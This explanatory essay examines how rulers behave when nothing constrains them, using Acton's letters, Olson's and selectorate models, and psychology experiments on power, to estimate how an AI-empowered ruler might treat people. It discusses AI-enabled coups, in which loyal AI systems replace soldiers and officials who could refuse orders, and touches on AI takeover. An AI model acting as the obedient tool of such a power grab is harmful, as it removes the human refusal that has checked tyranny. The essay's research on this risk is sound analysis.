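# How Unconstrained Rulers Behave, and What It Suggests About AI-Enabled Concentration of Power

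## What rulers do when nothing stops them, and why it matters for AI

An unconstrained ruler is one whom no court, legislature, party, army or electorate can reliably stop or remove. Historians, psychologists and political scientists have studied people who came close to that position, mostly to understand dictatorship. If AI systems took over the work that rulers now need people to do, one person or a small group might govern one or more countries without anyone else's help. The research is now also useful for estimating how badly such rulers would treat everyone else.

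80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide to the problem from a careers-advice organisation, makes the usual point that unchecked power can lead to tyranny and atrocities, as history shows. That is true, but it leaves open how often atrocities happen, how large they are and what causes them. The causes matter because AI would remove some and leave others. A ruler who kills because he fears a coup would have less reason to kill once a coup was impossible, but one who enjoys killing would still want to, and he would no longer need the help of people who might refuse.

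### Why rulers have needed people

A dictator who wants to arrest ten thousand opponents needs people to draw up the list, make the arrests and guard the cells, and he needs a working population to pay for it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from this fact. Armies need soldiers, governments need civil servants and economies need workers, which spreads power through a society whatever its constitution says. Any of these people can stall, strike, desert or refuse, and the paper describes reluctance to carry out illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. David Hume made much the same point in the eighteenth century when he wrote that a sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

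An army of machines need not have opinions of that kind. In Forethought's account, autonomous weapons and robots replace the soldiers and will not refuse their commander's orders. Loyal AI systems replace the civil servants and take over surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents. AI workers keep the economy running during a general strike. Eventually the ruler can replace even the allies who helped him into power. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, distinguish two kinds of dependence that AI could weaken in this way. Rulers have depended on a coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could stage a coup, and on ordinary people, whose labour and military service gave them some leverage.

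All of this assumes AI that is better than the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, public administration and hacking, and can run robots that fully replace soldiers and manual workers. It also assumes that the systems obey one person. Davidson and his co-authors do not expect that by default. They expect pressure for systems that put the law first, but worry that leaders will get around that pressure, especially in a crisis. It is therefore uncertain whether anyone could become an AI-empowered ruler, meaning a person or small group whose power rests more on obedient AI systems than on human supporters. How such a ruler would use that power is an older question, and discussions of it nearly always begin with a quote from Lord Acton.

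### What Acton was arguing about

"Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely" comes from a letter that Acton, a liberal historian and Roman Catholic, wrote to Mandell Creighton on 5 April 1887. Creighton was an Anglican clergyman who edited the *English Historical Review* and was partway through a long history of the papacy. Acton had just reviewed two volumes of that history for the journal, and *Acton on Moral Judgements in History* notes that he described the review to Creighton as "the work of an enemy".

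The *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* (1887) is a quarrel about how historians should judge the dead. Creighton had described the later medieval papacy as tolerant and enlightened, and Acton could not see how anyone could write that about popes who had built the Inquisition, with its own tribunal, officials and laws. Creighton wanted historians to make allowances for people who had carried great responsibilities. Acton replied that if historians presume anything about the powerful, they should presume guilt, and more strongly the greater the power, because historians' judgment has to replace that of the courts such people escape. He supports this rule with his famous sentence that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely, but he does not explain how office changes a person or how often it does.

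Acton's next sentence makes a different claim. "Great men are almost always bad men", he wrote, even when they have only influence and no authority, and authority corrupts them further. So he believed both that bad people rise and that office makes them worse. His examples don't fit either theory especially well. Elizabeth I was said to have asked a jailer to murder Mary Stuart, a rival for her throne, and William III ordered the destruction of a Scottish clan that had been slow to swear loyalty to him. Fear of losing the crown could explain both acts just as well.

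Creighton answered four days later. He conceded that men in power almost always have lower morals than most people, yet he saw in them "men like myself, sorely tempted by the possession of power". He added that the acts of the powerful depend on the force behind them, and that there is generally a point below which they cannot sink with impunity. This last remark is more useful than the dictum for thinking about AI, because other people set that limit, and a ruler who did not need other people might not have one.

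The historian Herbert Butterfield, in a text hosted by the online library Eliohs, pointed out that Acton used his maxim to condemn rulers, but it could just as well excuse them, because a ruler is less to blame if his office corrupted him.

### Four explanations of harmful rule

People who say that power "corrupts" can mean several different things, and an invented case helps to separate them. A president has been in office for six years when a newspaper prints a cartoon mocking him. He orders the police to break the cartoonist's hands.

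One explanation is selection, meaning that cruel or ruthless people are more likely to gain power. On this account, this president was always the sort of man who would do such a thing, and that helped him rise because gentler rivals gave way to him.

Or power may have corrupted him in the literal sense, by changing him while he was in office. Six years ago he would have laughed at the cartoon, but nobody has contradicted him since, and he has come to regard mockery as a crime.

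According to the release explanation, his character has not changed. Ever since he was a schoolteacher, he has wanted to hurt people who laughed at him. He held back then because he would have lost his job, but now nobody can punish him.

The last explanation is that rulers do harm out of insecurity, because they fear being overthrown, killed or punished. On this account, the president thinks his generals are watching for signs of weakness, and he minds the cartoon mainly because a colonel who sees it go unpunished may decide it is safe to remove him.

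More than one explanation may be true of the same man, and the cartoonist's injuries are the same in each version. It is especially easy to mistake selection, where abusive people seek power, for change, where power makes people abusive. In *Corruptible*, a book on who gets power, the political scientist Klaas retells the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, in which student volunteers who played guards became abusive. The usual conclusion is that the role made them abusive. In 2007, other researchers ran two versions of the recruiting advertisement, only one of which mentioned prison life. People who answered that version scored far higher on abusive and power-hungry traits. Some of the guards' behaviour may therefore have come from traits they already had, although a study of volunteers cannot show how the role then affected them.

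Who seeks office also depends on the system. Klaas describes an experiment in which students were paid according to dice rolls they reported themselves, so they could gain by lying. In India, where civil servants can collect bribes, the students who cheated were more likely to plan on joining the civil service. In Denmark, where the civil service is clean, the honest students were more likely to plan on joining it.

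### A ruler with nothing to fear

All four explanations predict roughly the same conduct while a ruler still has enemies, which may be why the dictum has lasted. Their predictions differ when he is completely secure.

| Explanation | What a completely secure ruler would do | What the outcome mostly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Stay the person he was, though cruelty that was only a means to power might stop | How he came to power |
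| Change in office | Get worse the longer he rules, even if he began as a decent man | How long he rules, and whether anyone still contradicts him |
| Release | Act at once on whatever he had held back, kind or cruel | What he privately wanted all along |
| Insecurity | Ease off | Whether he believes he is safe, which may take longer than being safe |

Writers on AI already disagree along these lines. Davidson makes a selection argument in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. He expects people who would seize power to have more than their share of "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy), and he points out that humans can be vengeful or sadistic. He also grants that such people often behave badly because it gets them something, and that someone who already leads the world and has every material comfort has less to gain by it. He still leans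 towards thinking a human takeover would be worse than a takeover by AI itself.

The essay *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* attributes most of the evil that leaders do to insecurity. CEV stands for "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what a person would want after learning more and thinking for longer. The essay argues that a leader who relies on few essential supporters has to buy off cronies, crush rivals and suppress everybody else to keep power. It calls this a "selection effect", meaning that the position requires this behaviour of whoever holds it. The term is confusing because it suggests nearly the opposite, that bad people get the position.

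The hopeful version of this argument is incomplete, because fear makes rulers careful as well as dangerous. As 80,000 Hours notes, governments have reasons to want healthy and contented subjects, since such people work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. Complete security would remove the motives for both purges and public health care, leaving the ruler to do whatever they happened to want. So even if the insecurity explanation is entirely right about the past, it doesn't guarantee that a secure ruler would be kind.

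### Degrees of constraint

Nobody has ever ruled without any constraint at all. Hume's emperor had his guards to think about. "Unconstrained" is always a matter of degree, and political scientists sort autocracies partly by who is in a position to limit the man at the top. The most widely used scheme comes from Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, which covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. It has four main types, besides hybrids and some rarer forms:

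- In a dominant-party regime, a ruling party controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security forces.
- In a military regime, the officer corps controls them, and the dictator has to reckon with his fellow officers.
- In a monarchy, a royal family does.
- In a personalist dictatorship, one person does, whether or not he wears a uniform.

The types classify a regime by whether anyone near the ruler can say no to him, not by how cruel the regime is. Personalist regimes usually score somewhat higher on a common index of democracy than party regimes or monarchies.

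Geddes, Wright and Frantz explain in *How Dictatorships Work* where that ability comes from. Officers have weapons and men under orders, so they can credibly threaten to remove a dictator who stops consulting them. The Turkish generals who voted for the coup of 1980 then governed through a council of service chiefs. Royal relatives can also remove a ruler. In 1970 the ruling family of Oman, with British support, had the sultan's son depose him for obstructing investment and development. But even a dominant party cannot limit a dictator who chooses its leaders. Zambia's ruling party dominated government for decades, but for years its leader, Kenneth Kaunda, chose the members of its executive committee himself.

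Personalist dictators come closest to unconstrained rule in the modern record, but they are also in great danger. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of personalist leaders who lost power ended up in exile, in prison or dead, compared with 37% in dominant-party regimes, with monarchs and military dictators in between. If personalist dictators behave worse than party leaders, it is therefore hard to tell whether the cause is a lack of restraint, the effect of years of unchallenged authority, or fear. An AI-empowered ruler could be free of both restraint and fear, and modern dictatorships offer few examples of that combination.

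### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can use formal models to work out mathematically what a self-interested ruler would do without any constraints. But they still have to assume what the ruler wants, which is much of what is in dispute. Laboratory experiments can assign power at random, which separates the effect of power from the effect of who gets it. But the power is small and supervised. A participant may control a little money or play the boss for an afternoon, with an experimenter nearby. Studies of dictators' personalities examine people who held real power, but the experts who rate a dictator's character usually know already what he did.

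Cross-national data cover hundreds of regimes with real lives at stake, so they help guard against generalizing from Hitler and Stalin alone. Dictatorships vary enormously. As Geddes and colleagues point out, they include both the fastest-growing and the worst-managed countries in the world, and some live peacefully with their neighbours and do not oppress their citizens. Geddes and colleagues also calculate that dictatorships committed nearly 85% of mass killings by governments between 1989 and 2010, excluding Rwanda. That figure compares dictatorships with democracies and does not separate secure dictators from insecure ones. The data are thinnest on dictatorships, where they would be most useful, because dictators tend to make decisions in secret, publish less than democracies do and sometimes falsify what they publish.

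Comparing secure rulers with insecure ones is the most direct test of the insecurity explanation, but even a king with an undisputed heir and a quiet country needed an army. The few histories of rulers who could do without their subjects' labour or consent come closest to the AI case in that one respect. Those rulers still depended on guards, agents and overseers, any of whom could refuse an order, report it or change sides, and no ruler in history has replaced them all.

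## What formal models predict when a ruler is free of constraints

A ruler who can do without other people exists only in theory. Economists and political scientists built the three best-known formal models of dictatorship to explain ordinary dictatorships, which have taxpayers, cronies and secret police. In two of the models, a selfish ruler has reasons to treat people tolerably, and the third explains why he may not know what they think of him. To study a ruler who needs nobody, it is useful to remove those reasons and see how the models then predict he would behave.

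### The stationary bandit

The economist Mancur Olson got the idea for his model from a book about a Chinese warlord. In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China, taxed it heavily and kept much of the proceeds for themselves. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, also used his army to suppress bandits, and most people in his territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) asks why they preferred him when he was also a thief.

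In Mancur Olson's model, a roving bandit takes everything, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. People who expect this produce very little. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect more in the long run by taking only part of what people make, so that they keep making it. He also has a reason to stop anyone from killing or maiming his subjects, since they pay him taxes.

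An example with invented numbers shows how far this restraint goes. Suppose a country produces 100 without taxes, and output falls to 100(1 − t) at a tax rate of t because people work less when they keep less. The ruler collects the rate times the output, or 100t(1 − t). At a rate of 10% he gets 9. At 90% he also gets 9, because output has fallen to 10. His revenue peaks at a rate of 50%, where output is 50 and he takes 25.

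So a completely selfish ruler leaves his subjects the other 25. They would keep much more under a government that taxed only what it needed, but roving bandits would leave them almost nothing. He will also pay for some public works. At a 50% tax rate he receives half of any extra output, so a road is worth it to him if it adds at least twice what it costs. He would not build a road that cost 10 and added 15, although the country would gain from it, because his share would be only 7.5. Olson calls this kind of stake in a country's output an "encompassing interest", and he compares the ruler to a rancher who makes sure his cattle are protected and have water.

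In *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, McGuire and Olson (1996) compare this ruler with a governing majority whose members also earn a living in the economy they tax. In the example above, a majority that earned a third of the country's income would set the tax rate at 25%, since higher taxes would reduce its own earnings too much. A majority that earned half or more would take nothing for itself. The dictator taxes more heavily because he benefits from his subjects' earnings only by taxing them.

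*Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that Olson's bandit is much like a profit-maximizer and that Stalin and Mao were not. Olson partly recognizes the problem, noting that palaces cost little compared with rulers' appetites for military power, prestige and larger domains, and that the Soviet dictators' preferences took a large share of the country's output. But a ruler who wants military power still needs revenue, so he fits the model well enough. The objection is stronger for a ruler who gives up revenue for something he wants more, for instance by killing productive people he distrusts.

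### How long the ruler expects to last

A self-interested ruler invests in his country only if he expects to stay in power long enough to benefit. Suppose a canal would cost him 10 now and bring him 2 a year in extra taxes, starting next year, for as long as he rules. If his chance of staying in power each year is p, he can expect 2p + 2p² + 2p³ and so on, which adds up to 2p/(1 − p). This is more than 10 only if p is above 5/6, or about 83%. He would therefore dig the canal if p were 90%, because he would expect 18 from it, but not if p were 80%, because he would expect only 8.

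The same arithmetic applies to theft. If a mill pays 2 a year in tax and the ruler could seize it and sell it for 10, he leaves it alone when his discount factor is above 5/6 and seizes the mill when it is below. In Olson's account, a ruler with no reason to care about future output has the same incentives as a roving bandit. This resembles the insecurity explanation of harmful rule, but it doesn't require fear, since a ruler who calmly expected to be gone within months would also strip the country.

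Olson thought this explained the old wish for the king to live long, as well as hereditary succession, because a king who cares about his heir plans further ahead. But no court can hold an absolute ruler to a promise not to confiscate property. His subjects know that he or a successor may one day put immediate gain first, so they invest less. Olson therefore expected autocracies to do well economically for about a generation at most.

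### Whom the ruler has to pay

Unlike Olson's model, selectorate theory assumes that someone is always trying to take the ruler's job. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) defines two groups that affect whether the ruler survives. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support he needs to stay in power. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) gives Saddam Hussein's Iraq as one example. All Iraqi adults could vote, but Saddam depended on the Republican Guard and a small group of his kinsmen.

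The ruler can buy support in two ways. Public goods, such as roads or courts, benefit everyone. Private goods, such as bribes, monopolies and immunity from the law, go only to the coalition. Suppose he has a budget of 100, which he can either spend on a public good worth 1 to each citizen or divide among the coalition as cash. Ten members would get 10 each in cash, so they would prefer cash. Two hundred members would get only half a unit each, so they would prefer the public good. The preference switches at 100 members. In a country of a million people, a coalition of ten would therefore choose 100 in cash over a public good worth a million in total.

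The ruler doesn't have to hand over the whole 100. A simple version of the theory in lecture slides from the University of Chicago's *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023) lets one work out the least he must spend. Say the selectorate has 1,000 members and the coalition ten. A challenger can offer to divide the whole treasury among his coalition, but he can't credibly promise anyone a lasting place in it, because once in power he will pick his own people. Each member of the selectorate therefore has one chance in a hundred of getting 10, which is worth 0.1 on average, so the challenger does better to offer the public good, which is worth 1 to everybody. The ruler can beat that by paying each of his ten supporters slightly more than 1, which costs him about 10 and leaves him about 90.

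| Coalition members | Each one's share of 100 | What they prefer | Least the ruler must spend | What he keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | Cash | 10 | 90 |
| 50 | 2 | Cash | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 1 | Either | 100 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.5 | The public good | 100 | 0 |

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues write that good policy depends on how many people the ruler has to satisfy, and that the ruler's civic-mindedness is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

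The ruler in the first row can buy loyalty cheaply because the model assumes that an insider who helps to overthrow him has only the same chance as everyone else of a place under the next ruler. The political scientist Jessica Weeks objects that insiders do not always lose their places when a ruler is ousted. A general who owes his post to the army, for example, may expect to keep it. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) she argues that insiders in some dictatorships can hold a leader accountable for his foreign policy decisions, but that personalist rulers face no insiders who can do so effectively. If all ten insiders were sure of their places, a challenger could offer them 10 each, and the ruler would have to spend his whole budget to match him. The public would gain nothing directly, since the money would still go to ten people, but the ruler would be much weaker.

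The statistical evidence for the theory is also disputed. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008), Clarke and Stone re-estimated the main results with what they considered the correct method, and the most important ones disappeared. They concluded that the apparent effect of coalition size came partly from its correlation with democracy. The scholars who developed the theory accepted the criticism of their method but still maintain that coalition size predicts what governments provide.

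A newer version of the theory contradicts Olson about the effects of security. In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita assume that a new leader takes support from whoever offers it and only gradually learns whom she can trust. Suppose she would prefer to drop half of her first coalition, and each year she identifies and drops three in ten of the unwanted members who remain. A member's risk of being dropped is then 15% in the first year, but a member who is still there in the sixth year has a risk of only about 4%. Members who feel safe have more to lose if she falls, so she can pay them less. They are also readier to put down revolts, so she has less need to keep the public content. In data on 165 countries from 1970 to 2019, public goods and freedoms declined as leaders stayed longer, though the decline was small compared with the differences between kinds of regime.

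In Olson's model, a secure ruler provides public goods such as canals, while in Melnick and colleagues' model, a secure ruler stops providing them. The models disagree because each leaves out a reason to provide public goods. Olson's ruler has no rivals to outbid, so he never needs public goods to buy support. In the other model, government revenue is fixed, so public goods never make the leader richer. A real ruler who becomes more secure has more reason to invest in future revenue but less need to buy support. Tests of the horizon argument on actual reigns therefore have to measure the net effect.

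### What frightened subjects hide

In both of these models, the ruler knows how secure his position is. The economist Ronald Wintrobe thought that dictators usually don't. In his 1998 book chapter *The Dictator's Dilemma*, he points out that a dictator has enormous power over his people but cannot use force or money to learn whether they really support him. The more he frightens them, the less they dare to say anything that might displease him, and the less he knows about their support. Wintrobe concluded that a more powerful dictator has more reason to be afraid.

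In *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) reply to Wintrobe that repression has two effects on a ruler's safety. It endangers him by hiding discontent. The paper opens with the example of Nicolae Ceauşescu, who walked onto a balcony in Bucharest in late 1989 expecting the crowd to support him, was visibly shocked when it jeered, and was dead within four days. But repression also protects a ruler by making an uprising easier to crush. Which effect is larger depends on how repressive the regime already is.

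In the model, the ruler is either popular or unpopular, and nobody knows for certain which. He hears public cheers or complaints, then decides whether to call out the security forces. An uprising succeeds only if he is unpopular and has not called them out. Suppose there is a 60% chance that he is unpopular, and his opponents will rise up if they believe that chance is above 20%.

In a mild regime, people might cheer an unpopular ruler only one time in ten. If they cheer, there is an 87% chance that he is popular, and nobody revolts. If they complain, he knows he is in trouble and calls out the forces, although this is expensive because he has to organize them almost from scratch.

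In a moderately repressive regime, people might cheer an unpopular ruler half the time, so cheers raise the probability that he is popular only to 57%. His opponents will still risk challenging him. If the harm to him from calling out the forces equals half the value he places on his office, he does better to hold them back and gamble that the cheers are sincere. He then loses office 43% of the time when he hears cheers.

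In a very repressive regime, people might cheer an unpopular ruler nine times in ten, so he learns almost nothing from the cheering. But he already pays his security forces, and if using them would lose him only a tenth of what office is worth, he uses them whether or not people cheer, and he never falls. With these numbers, increasing repression first makes the ruler less safe and then makes him safe again. Gehlbach and colleagues add that partly rigged elections can help a ruler at a middle level of repression, because a win that isn't a complete fraud can persuade his opponents that he may really be popular.

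A ruler's ignorance does harm even when the ruler stays in power. In *The Personalist Penalty*, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) suggest that personalist dictators may make worse decisions because the people around them tell them what they want to hear. One of their examples is a ruler who invades a neighbour after misjudging how hard it will resist.

### When the ruler needs nothing from anyone

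Now suppose machines bring the ruler 10,000 a year, what his subjects produce makes no difference to him, and nobody can remove him.

In Olson's model, the ruler both taxes and protects his subjects because they produce something he wants. Without that reason, he would not take half their harvest or dig them a canal. A long time horizon would no longer help them, because a canal that earns him nothing is not worth digging even if he is certain to rule forever.

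Selectorate theory gives a similar result. In the table, a smaller coalition leaves more of the budget to the ruler. A coalition of one would cost him 1, and if he needed no coalition, he would keep all 100. The theory does not predict what he would do with it. In a 2022 talk for the Harvard Growth Lab's *#DevTalks*, Bueno de Mesquita said that leaders can spend such money on pet projects or civic-minded ones, or put it in a Swiss bank account.

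The models predict neither service nor exploitation only if people are worth exactly nothing to the ruler, and small departures from that can matter a great deal. A purely greedy ruler would collect another 25 in tax on top of his 10,000 if he could. If his subjects lived on land he wanted for something else, greed would give him a reason to push them off it. Olson observes that hunting and gathering peoples had little or no incentive to keep slaves, because a captive could not produce enough beyond his own food to make guarding him worthwhile. This also meant they had no economic reason to keep a captive alive.

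Rulers may also stop needing labour and support at different times. King Leopold of Belgium, one of several rulers who came partway to the limiting case, needed the work of the people of the Congo but not their consent. A ruler who lives on oil revenue may have little use for his subjects' work but still fear a revolt. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, find that leaders facing a revolutionary threat may either suppress freedoms such as assembly or buy people off with more public goods, and that the choice depends partly on where their revenue comes from. Suppression reduces a ruler's revenue less if he doesn't live on what his subjects earn. The period in which a ruler no longer needs workers but still fears a revolt could therefore be more dangerous for the public than the period after it.

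The dictator's dilemma no longer endangers a ruler who has nothing left to fear. It could still hurt his subjects, because even if he means well, he won't find out that his plans for them are going wrong if people are too frightened to contradict him.

The rest of the ruler's behavior depends on what he wants. *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian* (Wintrobe, 1990) distinguishes two extreme types of dictator. The "tin-pot" wants palaces, Mercedes-Benzes and Swiss bank accounts, while the "totalitarian" wants as much power over the population as he can get. With 10,000 a year from machines, the tin-pot can have his palaces and ignore the population. The totalitarian would still want to control people even if they produced nothing, because control is his goal.

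Mild preferences would also matter much more than they do now. A ruler who cared enough about his subjects to spend 1% of his income on them would spend 100, four times the most he could have collected from them in tax. A ruler with a grudge against some of them could act on it for just as small a share of his income. Only evidence about people who have held power can show how common each kind of preference is.

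## Experiments on whether power changes people

A ruler who needed nobody would do whatever he wanted, so it matters whether ruling changes what people want. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s, often by assigning power at random, and their results support a weaker claim than Acton's dictum that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely." People with power act more freely, and many of them will use it to take money from others. But power does not reliably make people less kind on average. Much depends on what they were like beforehand and whether anyone is watching.

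### Simulated bosses

In 1972 David Kipnis had 28 business students supervise subordinates in a simulated task. He told only half the students that they had institutional powers to motivate people. Nearly all the students who had these powers used them. They also thought less of their subordinates' work and kept more distance from them than the other students did. Later researchers have often cited the experiment, but each group had only 14 people, and close modern replications are hard to find.

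Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed a broader theory, called approach-inhibition theory, in 2003. They argued that powerful people pay more attention to rewards, feel more cheerful, think quickly and automatically, and act with little restraint, while people without power watch for threats, feel worse, think more carefully and hold back. This is close to the release explanation, in which power lets people act on wishes they already had. But the theory also predicts that powerful people increasingly see others as a means to their own ends, which would be a change in how they think.

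Tyler Sabey and colleagues found good support for the theory in *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), which combines 1,712 effects from studies of 269,534 people. Power was more strongly linked to pursuing rewards than to ignoring threats, and it seemed to affect behaviour mostly through people's feelings. In the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), Sabey compares power to caffeine because he thinks it strengthens whatever is already there. The same research links power to helping others and speaking up, but also to aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment.

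That pattern is consistent with the caffeine comparison but doesn't prove it. Power may lead kind people to help and hostile people to attack, or it may make everyone more impulsive, so that the same person helps more and attacks more. Some of the links could also exist because bold and cheerful people find it easier to get power.

Wei and Jiao (2024), in *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, combined 245 samples and found that people's sense of power explained their behaviour better than the power they actually had. Actual power made people bolder by making them feel powerful, but it also directly made them more inhibited. A dictator who controls an army but fears his generals may therefore not behave like the confident bosses in these studies.

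### Leaders with real money to divide

Many experiments on power measure feelings or choices with little at stake. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues instead gave leaders control over cash. They recruited 478 business students in Switzerland and picked 162 at random to be leaders. Each leader had one or three followers, who sat in the same room but did not know which leader was theirs.

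A leader with one follower could keep the default payments of 220 points for himself and 190 for the follower. He could also give up 10 points to give the follower 20 more, or take an extra 50, in which case the follower lost 60 and their combined total fell. Some leaders could instead take an extra 150, which led to a loss of 180. If there were three followers, they shared the loss.

| Followers | Most the leader could gain | What that cost each follower | Estimated share of leaders who took extra |
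|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 60 | 39% |
| 3 | 50 | 20 | 61% |
| 1 | 150 | 180 | 59% |
| 3 | 150 | 60 | 78% |

Bendahan and colleagues count both extra followers and extra options as power, and conclude that power corrupts. Different incentives could explain much of the difference more simply. A leader with three followers could gain the same 50 points while doing each of them only a third of the harm, and a leader with the fourth option could gain three times as much. A student who would cheat a stranger for 100 points but not for 50 would look corrupted by the fourth option, even though his character was the same.

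Their other experiment, with 168 leaders, deals with part of this objection. Before anyone knew who would lead, the participants said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% chose the selfish option. The leaders then made fifteen decisions. After the fifth, 72 of them received two more followers, and after the tenth they could also take 150 points. Among leaders who had rejected the selfish option beforehand, 47% of those with low power never used it in the last ten decisions, compared with only 19% of those who gained power. So more power made people more likely to break a rule they had just endorsed, although more than half of the leaders with low power broke it too.

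Among leaders who gained power, the estimated probability of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% when they got more followers, a rise that could easily be chance, and then to 39% when they could take 150. Leaders whose situation stayed the same behaved about as well at the end as at the beginning. This looks more like people responding to a bigger temptation than like people gradually going bad, though one session is too short to rule out gradual change.

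These leaders had nothing to fear from their followers, who could not remove them, refuse the split or find out who had made it. So insecurity can't explain why about four in five of the most powerful leaders took the money. Insecurity may still explain most of the harm that real dictators do, since they have much more to lose. The experiment shows only that many people will harm others for gain when they are perfectly safe.

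Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) varied the same two kinds of power in *Does power corrupt the mind?* but also examined how leaders reasoned about moral issues. Leaders with more followers reasoned in a less principled way. This is better evidence that power changes people, because having more to gain doesn't obviously explain it.

### Change or release

To test whether power changes people's character or only frees them to act on it, researchers can measure character before giving people power. If power only frees them, considerate people should act more considerately once they have it, and selfish people more selfishly.

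*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles and colleagues, 2012) used a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment to test whether power affects people differently depending on their moral identity, which is roughly how much being a moral person matters to someone's self-image. People with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, while people with a strong one acted less selfishly.

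Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh reported a similar split in 2001. They compared communally oriented people, who pay attention to what others need, with exchange-oriented people, who expect something back for what they give. According to Bendahan and colleagues, power made the exchange-oriented people more self-interested. *Interpersonal Power* (Sturm and Antonakis, 2014) cites the same work as evidence that the effects of power are not always bad.

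Other results fit the release explanation less well. In Bendahan's experiment, leaders who scored high on honesty took less at the start, but gaining power affected them about as much as it affected everyone else. If good character reliably protected people from the effects of power, the honest leaders' behaviour should have changed less.

Mead (2018) and her co-authors tested whether power changes personality. They found that in some people it raised the part of narcissism that involves entitlement and exploiting others. According to the University of Melbourne's summary of the research, *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, this happened when power went to those who wanted it most. If that is right, selection and change in office reinforce each other, because the people who try hardest to get power are also the ones it makes worse.

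It is less clear whether such a change would last. Someone who feels entitled while in charge for half an hour may be back to normal later that day. A good test would take the power away again and see whether the change persisted. The editorial *Redefining power in social psychology* (2025) notes that researchers have lacked a validated measure of how it feels to gain or lose power, even though their experiments try to create that experience.

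### Leaders who might lose their position

*The essential tension between leadership and power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) reports five experiments on when leaders put their own position ahead of their group. Leaders mostly didn't do this unless they both had a strong desire to dominate others and might lose their position. Those leaders withheld valuable information from the group, excluded a highly skilled member and kept a capable member from having any influence over the task, much as a dictator might dismiss his best general for being too popular.

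Leaders with little desire to dominate did not behave this way even when their position was unstable. *On keeping your enemies close* reports three further experiments in which dominant leaders also tried to stay physically close to a group member who threatened their power, apparently to control the threat, but only when they could lose their position. These results support the insecurity explanation more directly than any other laboratory research. They also suggest that fear of losing power is most dangerous in people with a strong desire to dominate.

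The sabotage stopped when the group competed with another group, presumably because the leader then needed capable people. A ruler with no rivals at home or abroad would have no reason to sabotage talented people, but also wouldn't need them.

Psychologists have also asked whether power over others has different effects from control over one's own life. In a survey of 793 Polish adults, those who felt they had more power over others reported more verbal aggression, by about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale for each extra point of power. Those who felt more in control of their own lives reported less aggression, by nearly as much. A survey of 445 American employees found a similar but weaker pattern for willingness to exploit others.

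High positions usually bring both kinds of control, so their effects can partly cancel out. Among 557 Polish employees, top managers averaged 4.10 on verbal aggression and ordinary staff 3.80, a difference that could be due to chance. An unconstrained ruler would have a great deal of both kinds of control, but the surveys can't show how that would affect behavior, because they rely on self-reports and don't establish cause and effect. For example, bullying others may make people feel more powerful.

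How considerate people are also depends on how much power the other person has. *Actor and partner power are distinct and have differential effects* reports that people paid more attention to a partner's needs when the partner had power over them, and found the same in relationships with managers. People whose ruler no longer depended on them would not benefit from this effect.

### Politicians who won and lost

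Nearly all of this evidence comes from students and employees. In *Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians* (2016), Enemark and colleagues instead studied Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or narrowly lost an election. Chance largely decides elections that close, so the winners and losers should have been much alike before the winners took office. Both groups played games that measured reciprocity, meaning how far people treat others as others have treated them.

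The winners were more reciprocal, so holding office seems to have changed them. The researchers are careful not to call this an improvement, though it sounds like one, because returning favours helps both bribery and ordinary bargaining between lawmakers to work.

The result is also weak evidence about absolute power. A Zambian councillor has to deal with colleagues, officials and voters, and someone who never returns a favour won't get much done. The winners plausibly learned to return favours because the job rewards it. If so, a ruler who gains nothing from cooperating with people might lose the habit.

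How leaders get their position may also affect how they behave. In a laboratory experiment, Drazen and Ozbay found that elected leaders took more account of other people's interests than appointed leaders did, and they suggest that elected leaders were returning a favour to those who chose them. Someone who took power with the help of AI, rather than by election, would have no such favour to return.

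### Which findings have held up

Psychology experiments on power often don't give participants any real power. In the most common method, which Khademi, Schmid Mast and Zehnder (2021) describe, participants write about a time when they had power over someone else, or when someone had power over them. A control group writes about what happened to them yesterday. Researchers hope that remembering power makes people feel and act as though they had it now.

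Asking people to recall a time when they had power is inexpensive, but remembering power is different from having it, and participants may guess what the experimenter expects and play along. Mead and her co-authors report that recalling a time of power raised people's self-esteem, but giving them actual power over a group task did not. Attempts to repeat another finding, that feeling powerful improves golf putting, found little or no effect.

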